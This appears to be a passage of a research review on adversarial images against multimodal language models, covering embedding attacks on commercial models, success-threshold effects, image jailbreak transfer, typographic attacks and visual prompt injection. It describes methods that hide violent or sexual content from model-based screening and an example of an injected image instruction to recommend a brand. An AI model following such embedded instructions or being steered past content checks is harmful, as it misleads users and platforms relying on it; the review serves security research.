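Attacks succeed less often when the limit on pixel changes is tighter, and they still lose most of their success when the changes must be truly invisible. At the 16/255 limit, O-Attack's changes averaged about 11/255, roughly seven times the figure in the linear example, which can show up as faint mottling in smooth areas such as sky. When Nie and colleagues halved the limit to 8/255, average success on six of the models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026)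 reports a steeper drop for its own method, FRA-Attack, which filters out fine-grained parts of the gradient that tend to be peculiar to the surrogate. Its average success on three commercial models was 60.0% at 16/255, 28.3% at 8/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

### Are newer models harder to fool?

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of the same commercial models. Its PRAF-Attack method starts from a coarse version of the target, adds detail in stages and matches some of the encoders' intermediate layers. At the 0.5 threshold, its success rate fell from 92.5% on GPT-4o to 60.8% on GPT-5.4, and from 81.3% on Gemini 2.5 to 70.2% on Gemini 3.1. On Claude, it rose from 69.2% for version 4.6 to 76.5% for version 4.7.

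The lower figures for GPT-5.4 may reflect deliberate hardening or an encoder that has less in common with the surrogates. Later attacks have also succeeded more often. When Wang and colleagues ran M-Attack on GPT-5.4, it succeeded in 23.0% of attempts. Their own attack succeeded in 60.8% and O-Attack in 77.2%, all with the same budget and threshold. Testing GPT-5.4 with M-Attack alone would therefore have made it seem much safer than it was.

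*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces VISTA, another option for an attacker who can query the model. VISTA covers parts of the source image, records how a language model's descriptions change, and concentrates the alteration on the regions that affect the descriptions most. In tests on 100 pairs of images, using the looser threshold of 0.3 and 121 queries to the attacked model per image, it succeeded in 97% of attempts on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates fell only slightly, to 93%, 81% and 64%, when VISTA queried an open model instead, which keeps the attacker's queries out of the target company's logs.

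VISTA's apparent advantage over older attacks is less certain. On GPT-5, M-Attack did about as well, with 96%. The large gap is on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured only 9% for M-Attack. Yuan and colleagues measured 77.0% for M-Attack on the same model at the same threshold, which is higher than VISTA's own result. Wang and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both found rates above 40% for M-Attack on Claude 4.6 at the stricter threshold of 0.5, so the 9% looks like the outlier. The experiments used different surrogates and image pairs, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain why the results disagree so much.

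### One change for any image

All of these attacks compute a new change for every source image. The universal perturbations found on classifiers reused one change across images, but they were untargeted. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for a single change that, when added to any image, makes a commercial model describe a target the attacker has chosen.

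Lu and colleagues picked 100 target images. For each one, they computed a change using 20 photographs and tested it on 30 others, again with a budget of 16/255 and a success threshold of 0.3. On the new photographs, the changes succeeded in 61.7% of attempts with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with a Claude model. An ordinary attack doesn't generalise this way. On GPT-4o, FOA-Attack's changes succeeded in 93.0% of attempts with the photographs they were made for, but in 3.3% when added to different photographs.

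Success depended mostly on the variety of photographs used to compute the change. With two photographs instead of 20, the success rate on new pictures with GPT-4o was only 9.0%, although the change worked almost perfectly on the original two. With few examples, the change apparently relies on details of those particular pictures. A universal change is weaker than one computed for a single picture, but the attacker can compute it in advance and add it to any picture instantly.

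### How the definition of success changes the figures

Under the usual instructions, the judge checks whether two descriptions have the same main subject and ignores wording and fine details. A score between 0.3 and 0.5 means the descriptions share a general theme but are otherwise different. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 means they have the same subject but differ in perspective or are missing details, and 1.0 means they are nearly identical. With a threshold of 0.3, some descriptions of a different subject therefore count as successes.

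Many descriptions mix the source and target images. In one of O-Attack's examples, the source image shows a motorboat and the target shows a group of sheep in a field. Claude 4.6 described three sheep looking out of the back of a red truck with a boat loaded on top. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 described sheep in the cabin of a speedboat and called the image surreal and edited. Whether a mixed description counts as a successful attack depends on the threshold the researchers set.

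Yuan and colleagues reported results at four thresholds, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Attack and model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRA-Attack on Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| FRA-Attack on GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| FRA-Attack on Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| M-Attack on Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5% | 49.2% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
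| Zhao and colleagues' attack on Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Four older attacks, including the one by Zhao and colleagues, scored zero on every commercial model in the comparison at the strictest threshold. They scored only 0% or 1% at 0.5, so the strict threshold isn't the main reason they failed. The threshold matters far more for the newer attacks. FRA-Attack nearly always succeeds on Claude Opus 4.6 by the loosest definition, but only in about one attempt in eight by the strictest. Wang and colleagues report that PRAF-Attack succeeds on GPT-4o 92.5% of the time at 0.5 and 20.6% at 0.9.

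A threshold of 0.9 is too strict for most purposes. Two descriptions of the same photograph might not reach it, and someone told that a photo of a motorboat shows sheep is misled even if the description gets the target's number of sheep wrong. A threshold of 0.5 better reflects whether people are misled. There is some support for 0.3 from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, who had people check 300 results and found 93.7% agreement with the automatic verdict. But their keyword counts are less favorable. VISTA succeeded in 97% of attempts on GPT-5, but only 39% of the descriptions matched at least two of the target's three keywords, and 22% matched all three.

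The judge can also count successes that probably have little to do with the attack. On Google's open model Gemma 3, the four older attacks in Yuan and colleagues' test passed the 0.3 threshold in 54% to 68% of attempts, while on the other open models they never exceeded 11%. It seems unlikely that four weak attacks would all work on one model. More likely, something about Gemma's descriptions led the judge to rate them as similar whatever the images showed. Scoring descriptions of the unaltered source images against the targets would measure this effect.

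Results also depend on whether every attack has the same budget for changing the image. One of the four older attacks, AdvDiffVLM, uses an image generator to make its changes. Yuan and colleagues limited it to a budget of 16/255, and it succeeded in 1% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the 0.5 threshold. Wang and colleagues let it follow its own procedure and measured a 30.4% success rate on Claude 4.6, but its images had visible flaws.

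### What the attacker gains

Altering an image this way most directly makes a model describe it falsely, but it also makes the model answer questions about it wrongly. When Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about the source photographs, average accuracy was 60.7% on the unaltered photographs and 16.1% on the altered ones, even though O-Attack had not used the questions to make the alterations. Similarity scores understate this damage because an attack counts as a failure if the model describes neither the source nor the target.

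An attacker can also hide what an image shows. Nie and colleagues altered pictures of violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking scenes, and asked models whether each was unsafe. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unaltered pictures as unsafe, but only 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. In some cases a model described a violent scene as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen. A platform that relies only on such a model to screen uploads would let nearly all of these altered pictures through. Hiding content is easier than imposing a precise description, because any harmless description will do.

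Search systems are vulnerable in a similar way. Many embed a query and return the stored items with the closest embeddings. An attacker who moves an image's embedding next to those of popular queries can make the image appear in unrelated searches or keep it out of relevant ones. Zhang and colleagues showed that this works for retrieving sounds.

At best, these attacks give the altered image the same effect as the target image, so they do not make a model obey a harmful request. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon when the user attaches a photograph of cats, it will normally also refuse when the user attaches a photograph of a butterfly altered to have the cats' embedding. An attacker could in principle choose a picture of written instructions as the target. But Yuan and colleagues did not design FRA-Attack for images full of text, and its low scores at strict thresholds suggest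 that details as fine as lettering would rarely carry over from the target.

A false description can still do harm if software acts on it, even when the model follows its instructions. For example, an agent that compares product photographs before buying, or checks a camera image before opening a gate, could take the wrong action. Yuan and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these models as the only check in safety-critical decisions.

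## Whether an attack on one model works on another

Adversarial images prepared on one image classifier often work on others. For multimodal language models, the evidence is mixed. Images with altered embeddings fool commercial models in most attempts, but an image that jailbreaks one open model usually has no effect on another.

### Transfer between classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that images altered to fool one network can also fool another. They trained two networks of the same design, each on a different half of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, then altered test digits by the smallest amount that fooled the first network. The second network got 5.9% of these digits wrong, compared with 2.4% of digits with random noise of about the same size. When the average change was increased from about 0.06 to 0.1 of the brightness range, the second network got 43% wrong, compared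 with 2.7% for random noise. The smallest change that fools a network barely crosses its boundary between two classes. Another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place, but a larger change in the same direction often crosses both.

An attack on one model can work on a model of a different kind. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tested this with neural networks, decision trees and other classifiers trained on handwritten digits. A decision tree misclassified 87% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression, a simple linear model. Neural networks were harder to fool, with error rates between 0.8% and 38% depending on which model the digits had been altered to fool. The researchers also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They used 800 queries to each classifier to train a surrogate, a model that imitates it, and then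 made Amazon's classifier misclassify 96% of their altered inputs and Google's 89%. These high rates come from a setting that favoured the researchers, who had also chosen the data that the hosted classifiers learned from.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested larger networks on ordinary photographs. They took 100 photographs that five well-known classifiers all labelled correctly, and altered them to fool one classifier at a time. Between 61% and 95% of the altered photographs also fooled another classifier, depending on the pair. The changes were large, averaging about 23 brightness levels. Changes of less than two levels were enough to fool the attacked classifier but did not transfer well.

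Targeted attacks were much less successful. When Liu and colleagues altered a photograph so that one network gave it a particular wrong label, other networks often got it wrong too, but almost never with that label. The researchers found that the gradients of different networks were nearly at right angles to each other, although the boundaries around the correct class lay in similar places. That fits the results, since many more directions lead out of the correct class than into one particular wrong class. When the researchers altered images to fool several networks at once, a large proportion also received the intended label from a network they hadn't attacked. Some worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service, although the researchers knew nothing about its model or training data.

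Targeted transfer has improved since then. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trained a network to generate the changes and reports a 47% success rate between two classifiers of different designs. That was nearly nine times the rate of the best earlier attack that optimised each image separately. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. Adversarial images therefore don't always transfer between classifiers, but they do so most reliably when the attack is untargeted and the changes are fairly large.

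### Image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer, using more than 40 open models. Earlier results had given good reason to expect that they would. Attackers with access to a model's weights could jailbreak it with an image, text jailbreaks prepared on open models had worked on commercial ones, and adversarial images had transferred between classifiers.

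They looked for universal jailbreaks, single images that work with many harmful requests. They paired harmful requests with compliant answers and adjusted an image until the attacked model was likely to give those answers. The pixels could take any value, so the image didn't have to stay close to a photograph. They then tried the image with new requests. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how harmful and how useful each reply would be to someone with bad intentions, so gibberish didn't count as a success.

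Most of the models came from Prismatic, a collection of open models that combine various encoders and language models in a common framework. The researchers built 18 more with newer language models. This let them compare models that shared an encoder, a language model, both or neither.

The researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on its own model within 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The attacks almost never transferred to another model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. The researchers then optimised images against three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, in about as many steps as a single model had taken, but failed on every model outside the group. That failure is surprising because attacking several networks at once had made targeted attacks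 transfer between classifiers.

Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between nearly identical models. Four models started with the same encoder, language model and random projector weights, and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. An image prepared on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was prepared on. Further training also weakened the attack. An image prepared on a model after one pass through its training data raised the score of the same model after three passes from about 30% to about 40%.

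Attacking eight near-identical models at once brought the score on a ninth close to the maximum, with one exception. No image transferred to a model whose projector the researchers had trained alone before training it together with the language model, as LLaVA's developers did. That model had started from the same encoder and language model as the others, and the researchers took the result as strong evidence that the connection between the two matters for transfer.

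Schaeffer and colleagues say that transferable image jailbreaks may still exist. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks and write that better optimisation might have changed the results. Their caution is reasonable because, only a year earlier, weak text attacks had made language models look safer than they were.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined an apparent counterexample. Niu and colleagues had reported image jailbreaks that transferred between open models, but they counted any reply that didn't start with a stock refusal as a success, and they didn't measure how often the models complied without the image. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the request from one of the published examples to the same model, LLaVA, without an image and got almost the same reply.

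### Two networks that compute the same function

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on an input that models share can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal representation generally can't, because each model arranges its representation differently.

Their argument starts with a network that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and computes its output as a weighted sum of them:

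$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network has the same representation rotated by a matrix $Q$, and its weights are rotated to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T} w$$

The two rotations cancel, because $\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w^{T} Q\, Q^{-1} \phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. The networks give the same output for every input, including adversarial ones, so an attack that changes $x$ transfers perfectly.

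Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$, and the second's changes by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. These changes can differ. For example, suppose the first network stores the pair $(a, b)$ and outputs the first number, while the second stores $(-b, a)$ and outputs the second number. Both output $a$. Adding 1 to the first stored number in each network raises the first network's output by 1 but doesn't change the second's.

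For a fixed length, the most damaging $\delta$ against the first network points in the same direction as $w$. The transfer ratio, which is the damage to the second network divided by the damage to the first, is then

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the rotated copy is equally likely to point in any direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length one. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so the average square is $1/H$ and the typical size of $R$ is $1/\sqrt{H}$. Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters use representations of 4,096 numbers, which gives

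$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

The second network typically suffers less than 2% of the damage, and half the time the attack pushes its output in the wrong direction. The chance of a much larger effect is tiny. Gupta and colleagues use the bound

$$\Pr\big(|R| \ge t\big) \le 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

and for $t = 0.1$ this is $2e^{-20.475} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-9}$. So the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below 3 in a billion. Random noise barely moves a classifier's score for the same reason.

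The researchers acknowledge that real models aren't random rotations of each other. A more basic difficulty in applying the argument to images is that an image is an input, and every model receives the same pixels. If two multimodal models responded identically to every image, a jailbreak image would transfer between them no matter how differently they worked inside. The transfer failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found must therefore mean that the models respond differently to these unusual images. Gupta and colleagues get around this difficulty by treating text as the real input of a multimodal language model. In models like LLaVA, developers attach the encoder and projector to a finished language model, so an image acts more like a set of vectors inserted into the language model's internal activity. The mathematics doesn't show that this analogy is right.

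### Tests on real networks

The theory fits results from classifiers well. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of the image classifier ResNet18 that differed only in their random seed. When they changed an image's pixels to make one copy choose a particular wrong class, the same change worked about as often, or slightly less often, on the other copies. Changes added to a hidden layer worked just as well on the attacked copy but rarely on the others. Changes to the first hidden layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the copies differed little that early in the network. The ten copies were much more alike than the five networks Liu and colleagues used, which may explain why the pixel attacks transferred well here while targeted attacks transferred poorly in Liu's study.

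For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are vectors that are placed before the user's words and need not match any real word. They optimised 80 such vectors to jailbreak one model, then tested them on other models with representations of the same size. The soft prompts almost never worked on models from other developers, whereas text jailbreaks had transferred between such models. The comparison is imperfect because the soft prompts were also unreliable on the models they were made for.

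The next experiment tested whether similar representations are enough for transfer. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved versions during training, producing 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred between these models, often with no loss of success. The average cosine similarity between the internal vectors of related models was above 0.9. It was below 0.05 for independently developed models, about the same as for random directions.

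Gupta and colleagues first tested text attacks on multimodal models. They developed jailbreak suffixes on two Prismatic models at a time and tried them on 14 others, with no image. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They tended to be higher when the language models came from the same family, while the choice of encoder seemed to make little difference. The researchers then optimised attacks on the vectors that the language model normally receives from the projector, leaving out the encoder and projector. These attacks transferred, and the researchers concluded that the projector stops image jailbreaks from transferring.

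They also ran 100 ordinary thumbnail photographs through the models. No two models represented the photographs similarly after the projector, which produces the vectors that enter the language model. But by the last layer of the language model, models built on the same language model represented the photographs almost identically.

### Why embedding attacks transfer anyway

Embedding attacks don't fit a simple version of this explanation, because they also enter through the pixels yet transfer to commercial models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some image attacks transfer, but note that those attacks pursue different goals from universal jailbreaks or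 use recognisable content. They leave open which difference matters.

A possible explanation for both sets of results is that models represent the meaning of images similarly but differ in how image vectors affect the language model. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested it directly.

All developers train their models to call a dog a dog. The vectors that represent a dog in one model may be very different from those in another, but each model has learned to interpret its own. An attacker therefore only has to add the faint patterns that encoders generally associate with dogs to a picture, and each model will produce the word "dog". When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy altered a picture of a panda to resemble a picture of a dog, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a dog. Ilyas and colleagues' claim that networks learn many of the same faint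 patterns from their training data would also explain this result.

Optimising a jailbreak image can produce any vectors that make the attacked language model more likely to comply, and these probably don't correspond to anything a picture would normally show. Developers never train their models to respond to such vectors in a particular way, so each model responds differently. That would explain why training the projector in a different order was enough to stop a jailbreak from transferring.

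The effect of using several surrogates supports the same conclusion. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks on AI agents that must stay within a price limit, reports success rates on GPT-4o of 13% and 16% with each of two surrogates alone, and 41% with both. Attacking several models at once favours changes that work on all of them, which should help against other models only if they share the same weakness. It helped with classifiers and GPT-4o, but in experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, even using eight surrogates didn't help a jailbreak work on models outside the group.

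The overlap between encoders is only partial, though. The same paper reports, as preliminary figures, that an attack based on CLIP succeeded in 82% of attempts on CLIP itself, 52% on the closely related EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT.

Part of the difference may well come from how much work has gone into each kind of attack. Embedding attacks from 2023 almost never succeed on today's commercial models either, and Schaeffer and colleagues used no refinements comparable to those in newer embedding attacks. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the simple embedding attacks of 2023 did transfer between open models, while the jailbreaks failed even between models that had the same encoder.

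### Jailbreaks that partly transfer

The explanation also needs to account for newer image jailbreaks, which transfer better. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a universal image on a single open model. On three small commercial models, the attack succeeded in 32% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the plain requests. The attack also rewords the request, and the 20% baseline appears to leave out both the image and the rewording, so the image may account for only part of the increase. On four open models, the researchers tested the rewording alone, which succeeded about a quarter of the time on one set of harmful requests. Adding the image raised this to 58%.

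The image transferred because Cui and colleagues restricted the optimisation to smoother patterns that still worked when the image was moved or rotated. Without these restrictions, average success on the other models was 30%, hardly better than with the rewording alone. Shapes resembling letters appeared in the image when the restrictions were applied. The researchers suggest that such shapes work on many models because developers commonly train models to read text in pictures. This supports the idea that different models interpret images in similar ways, since the jailbreak began to transfer when the image contained recognisable shapes.

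Results from October 2026 are harder to interpret. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreak images on the open model Qwen3-VL. The images succeeded in 70% of attempts on InternVL3.5 and 79% on Gemma 3, where plain requests succeeded only about 5% of the time. The rates were 42% on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Schaeffer and colleagues, they made a new image for each request. They also guided the attack with small classifiers trained on the target model's responses to earlier jailbreak images, so the results don't show transfer in the strict sense.

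But the classifiers can't be the whole explanation. An older method, FORCE, makes the attack less dependent on features peculiar to the surrogate, and it reached 66% and 75% on the same two open models in the same tests. *FORCE* (2025) traces the earlier failures to the fragility of the jailbreak images. A pixel change of only 0.03 in an unfavourable direction stopped an image from working even on the model it was made for. Such an image is also likely to fail on a model with slightly different weights.

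If jailbreaks fail to transfer mainly because they are fragile, more stable ones should transfer, whether or not the images look like anything. If transfer depends on shared meaning, the images that transfer should contain something that other encoders detect, such as the letter-like shapes that Cui and colleagues found. A first check, which would take fairly little compute, is to run the successful images through a range of unrelated encoders.

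### An experiment that could refute the explanation

Comparing jailbreaks with embedding attacks changes both the method of attack and the kind of output sought. A jailbreak has to overcome a model's safety training, which varies between developers, but safety training doesn't stop a model from describing a dog. A fairer test would use harmless outputs for both kinds of attack.

Researchers could choose several independently built models as surrogates and others as targets, then prepare two sets of images with the same budget and refinements. In the first set, they would alter each picture to resemble a different picture. In the second, they would alter each picture so that the surrogates answer any question with the same unrelated sentence, such as a weather report. They would also have to keep the second set's embeddings in a range of other encoders close to those of the original pictures,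 so that the altered pictures still appear to show the same things.

If the second set transferred about as often as the first, the explanation would be wrong. That would mean models share a way of being steered that doesn't depend on what an image seems to show. If only the first set transferred, safety training couldn't be the reason. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Bailey and colleagues optimised images against two models at once for purposes other than jailbreaking and failed to show transfer. This is a little evidence, but two surrogate models are too few to settle the matter.

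If this explanation is right, embedding attacks should also fail between models whose encoders learned from very different pictures, even if the models share a language model. Gupta and colleagues mention research suggesting that the internal representations of different models become more alike as the models grow. If that includes the vectors through which images reach the language model, universal image jailbreaks could start to transfer even if the attacks don't improve. Their experiments covered only models with a separate encoder and projector, so they provide little evidence about models that developers train on text and images together from the start.

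## Inputs with no limit on change, and text inside images

Attacks on image classifiers usually keep every pixel within a few brightness levels of the original, but the image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had no such limit. Researchers need a limit when the correct output depends on the picture, but not when the output would be unacceptable for any picture. Without a limit, an attacker may not need to calculate pixel changes, because many models will follow instructions written in the image.

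### Why classifier research limited the change

Suppose an attacker turns a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog, and a classifier labels it "dog". The classifier is right. To show that it is wrong, a researcher has to know the correct label of the altered picture, and nobody can check millions of altered pictures by hand. If no pixel has changed by more than 8/255, though, the picture almost certainly still shows a cat and the old label still applies. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give this as the reason for the rule. A classifier $f$ resists small changes to an image $x$ with correct label $y(x)$ if

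$$f(x+\delta) = y(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ stands in for the condition that really matters, $y(x+\delta) = y(x)$, which nobody can compute.

A pixel budget is a crude substitute for judging whether two pictures look alike. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but next to a sharp edge between black and white it changes pixels by up to 255 levels, about 32 times the usual budget. A budget large enough to allow the shift would also allow changes that turn the pictured object into something else. A second network could judge similarity instead, but Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point out that an attacker could fool both networks at once.

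### Few real attackers face this limit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real attacker who would have to keep changes invisible in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop it or add a wide border to get past a filter, because the viewers also want the stream to get through. A spammer writes a message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything up to the camera.

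Papers on defences often mentioned an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no expertise and works every time. Carmakers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

A defence tested only against small changes can fail against larger ones. One by Mądry and colleagues had withstood every attack on handwritten digits that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 of the brightness range. It failed on every image when Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, by as much as they liked, though the digits were still easy to read. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of it.

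Some attackers can submit ordinary, unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong, and many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased the model's error rate on such pictures. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with this part of the argument because he thought the number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker could find and reuse them. His objection is a good one when the attacker has the gradient, but someone uploading one picture after another to get past a filter benefits from every ordinary mistake.

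Carlini, Athalye and colleagues accept that the limit on change doesn't match real threats. They argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom, and Mangal and colleagues call resistance to small changes a minimal requirement. This argument holds for anyone who can upload an image file, since an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones. Resisting small changes is therefore necessary for uploaded files, but not sufficient. The argument is weaker for an attacker who has to work through a camera and can't set each pixel exactly.

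### When the picture doesn't decide what is wrong

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why research on jailbreaks dropped the limit. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An attack succeeds when the model gives an output that it should not give.
2. For a classifier, the picture determines which outputs those are. "Dog" is wrong for a cat and right for a dog.
3. Without a limit, an attacker could get the output "dog" by supplying a picture of a dog, so researchers need the limit to tell an error from a correct answer.
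4. Working instructions for building a weapon are unacceptable whatever the picture shows.
5. No change to the picture can make them acceptable, so researchers don't need a limit to recognise a successful attack.

If $H$ is the set of harmful outputs, a model is safe when its output $f(x,q) \notin H$ for every image $x$ and question $q$. This condition doesn't involve an original image, so there is no distance between $x$ and an original to measure.

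The condition for unauthorised actions is slightly different, because sending an email is fine if the user asked for it. The user's request $q$ determines a set of permitted actions $A(q)$, and the model is safe when $f(x,q) \in A(q)$ for every $x$. An attacker who controls only the image can't add anything to $A(q)$, however much they change it.

The fourth step has exceptions. If a user asks for a transcript of a threatening letter, the transcript should contain the threats. Rando and colleagues likewise don't count it as a new weakness when a model repeats harmful text because someone asked it to. Such cases are one reason researchers find it hard to define harm when they score defences.

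In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked LLaVA and other open models with images that started as random pixels. They allowed arbitrarily large changes and reported their size only to show how easy the attacks were. They noted that a malicious user has no need to disguise the image, but a third party whose image reaches the model through an honest user may have to.

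A model could therefore resist every change of up to 8/255 to every ordinary photograph and still be controlled by an image that looks like television static. Some researchers think jailbreaks should still be easier to prevent than classification errors, because the developer only has to block certain outputs, not decide what a picture shows. Rando and colleagues doubt this because an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

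### Where a limit still matters

An attacker still can't change a picture without limit if people also need to understand it. Someone who posts an intimate photograph to harass the person in it needs that person to stay recognisable. The altered pictures of violence that Nie and colleagues got past GPT-5.5 would be useless to an attacker if people could no longer see the violence. But the attacker can still add a border or visible noise, as long as the content is preserved. Testing a content filter only with changes of up to 8/255 therefore leaves out many of the attacks it is likely to face.

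Medical images come closer to the classifier researchers' assumptions. Suppose someone alters a scan so that a model reports a tumour and an insurer pays for treatment. If a radiologist also reads the scan, perhaps next to last year's, the change has to be subtle enough for the radiologist to miss, so a small limit on the change is a reasonable approximation. But the fraudster could instead submit another patient's scan. The model would then describe the image correctly but be wrong about the patient, and resistance to small changes would not help. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that a good forged cheque can fool both the machine and the bank teller, whereas the teller will catch a cheque that fools only the machine as soon as they look at it.

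### Words that change what CLIP sees

The easiest way to alter an image without a limit on the change is to write on it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that some neurons in CLIP, the model whose encoder LLaVA uses, responded to a thing, to drawings of it and to its written name. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, one neuron responded to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs, and they used it to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. In another of their examples, described by The Decoder, CLIP recognised an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod". These are called typographic attacks, and OpenAI noted that they require only pen and paper.

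Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the title on a book cover, so learning to read probably helped CLIP match pictures to captions in training. As a result, adding a note with the word "iPod" on it moves a picture's embedding towards the word's embedding. This resembles an embedding attack, but the attacker doesn't need a gradient or a surrogate model.

The weakness is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average. Text added by computer misled the models about as well as real handwriting. The paper also describes research that traced the effect to particular parts of CLIP's later layers that copy information about text into the summary vector for the whole picture. *Dyslexify* (2025) presents a defence that finds and suppresses these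 parts without retraining the model. The defence may do little for a language model like LLaVA, which receives the patch vectors instead of the summary vector. Such a model also has to read text in images, because people ask it about receipts, forms and street signs.

### Instructions inside images

A multimodal language model may correctly describe an apple with a note saying "iPod" stuck to it, but can still go wrong if the note contains an instruction. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker's instructions are in the prompt itself, from indirect injection, in which they are in a web page or other outside content that the model processes. In visual prompt injection, the instructions are in an image.

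Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and a picture on the page contains an instruction for AI systems to recommend a certain brand of kettle. A model that adds the recommendation has read the instruction correctly but mistakenly treated it as a request from the user. In a perturbation attack, by contrast, the model is wrong about what the picture shows.

Better perception doesn't protect a model against visual prompt injection, and may make it more vulnerable. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that places text in a physical scene and chooses wordings that another model can read easily, on the grounds that models are more likely to follow text they can read. Training a model to ignore small pixel changes wouldn't help either, because the instruction doesn't depend on them. Most image jailbreaks failed to transfer between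 models, but this attack doesn't have that problem, because every model that can read English receives the same sentence.

### How often models comply

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, gave four models 1,000 harmful requests, first as typed text and then as black text on a white image. They turned off the extra safety filters on the three commercial models and used GPT-4o to judge whether each model complied.

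| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Image, clear text | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Image, low contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
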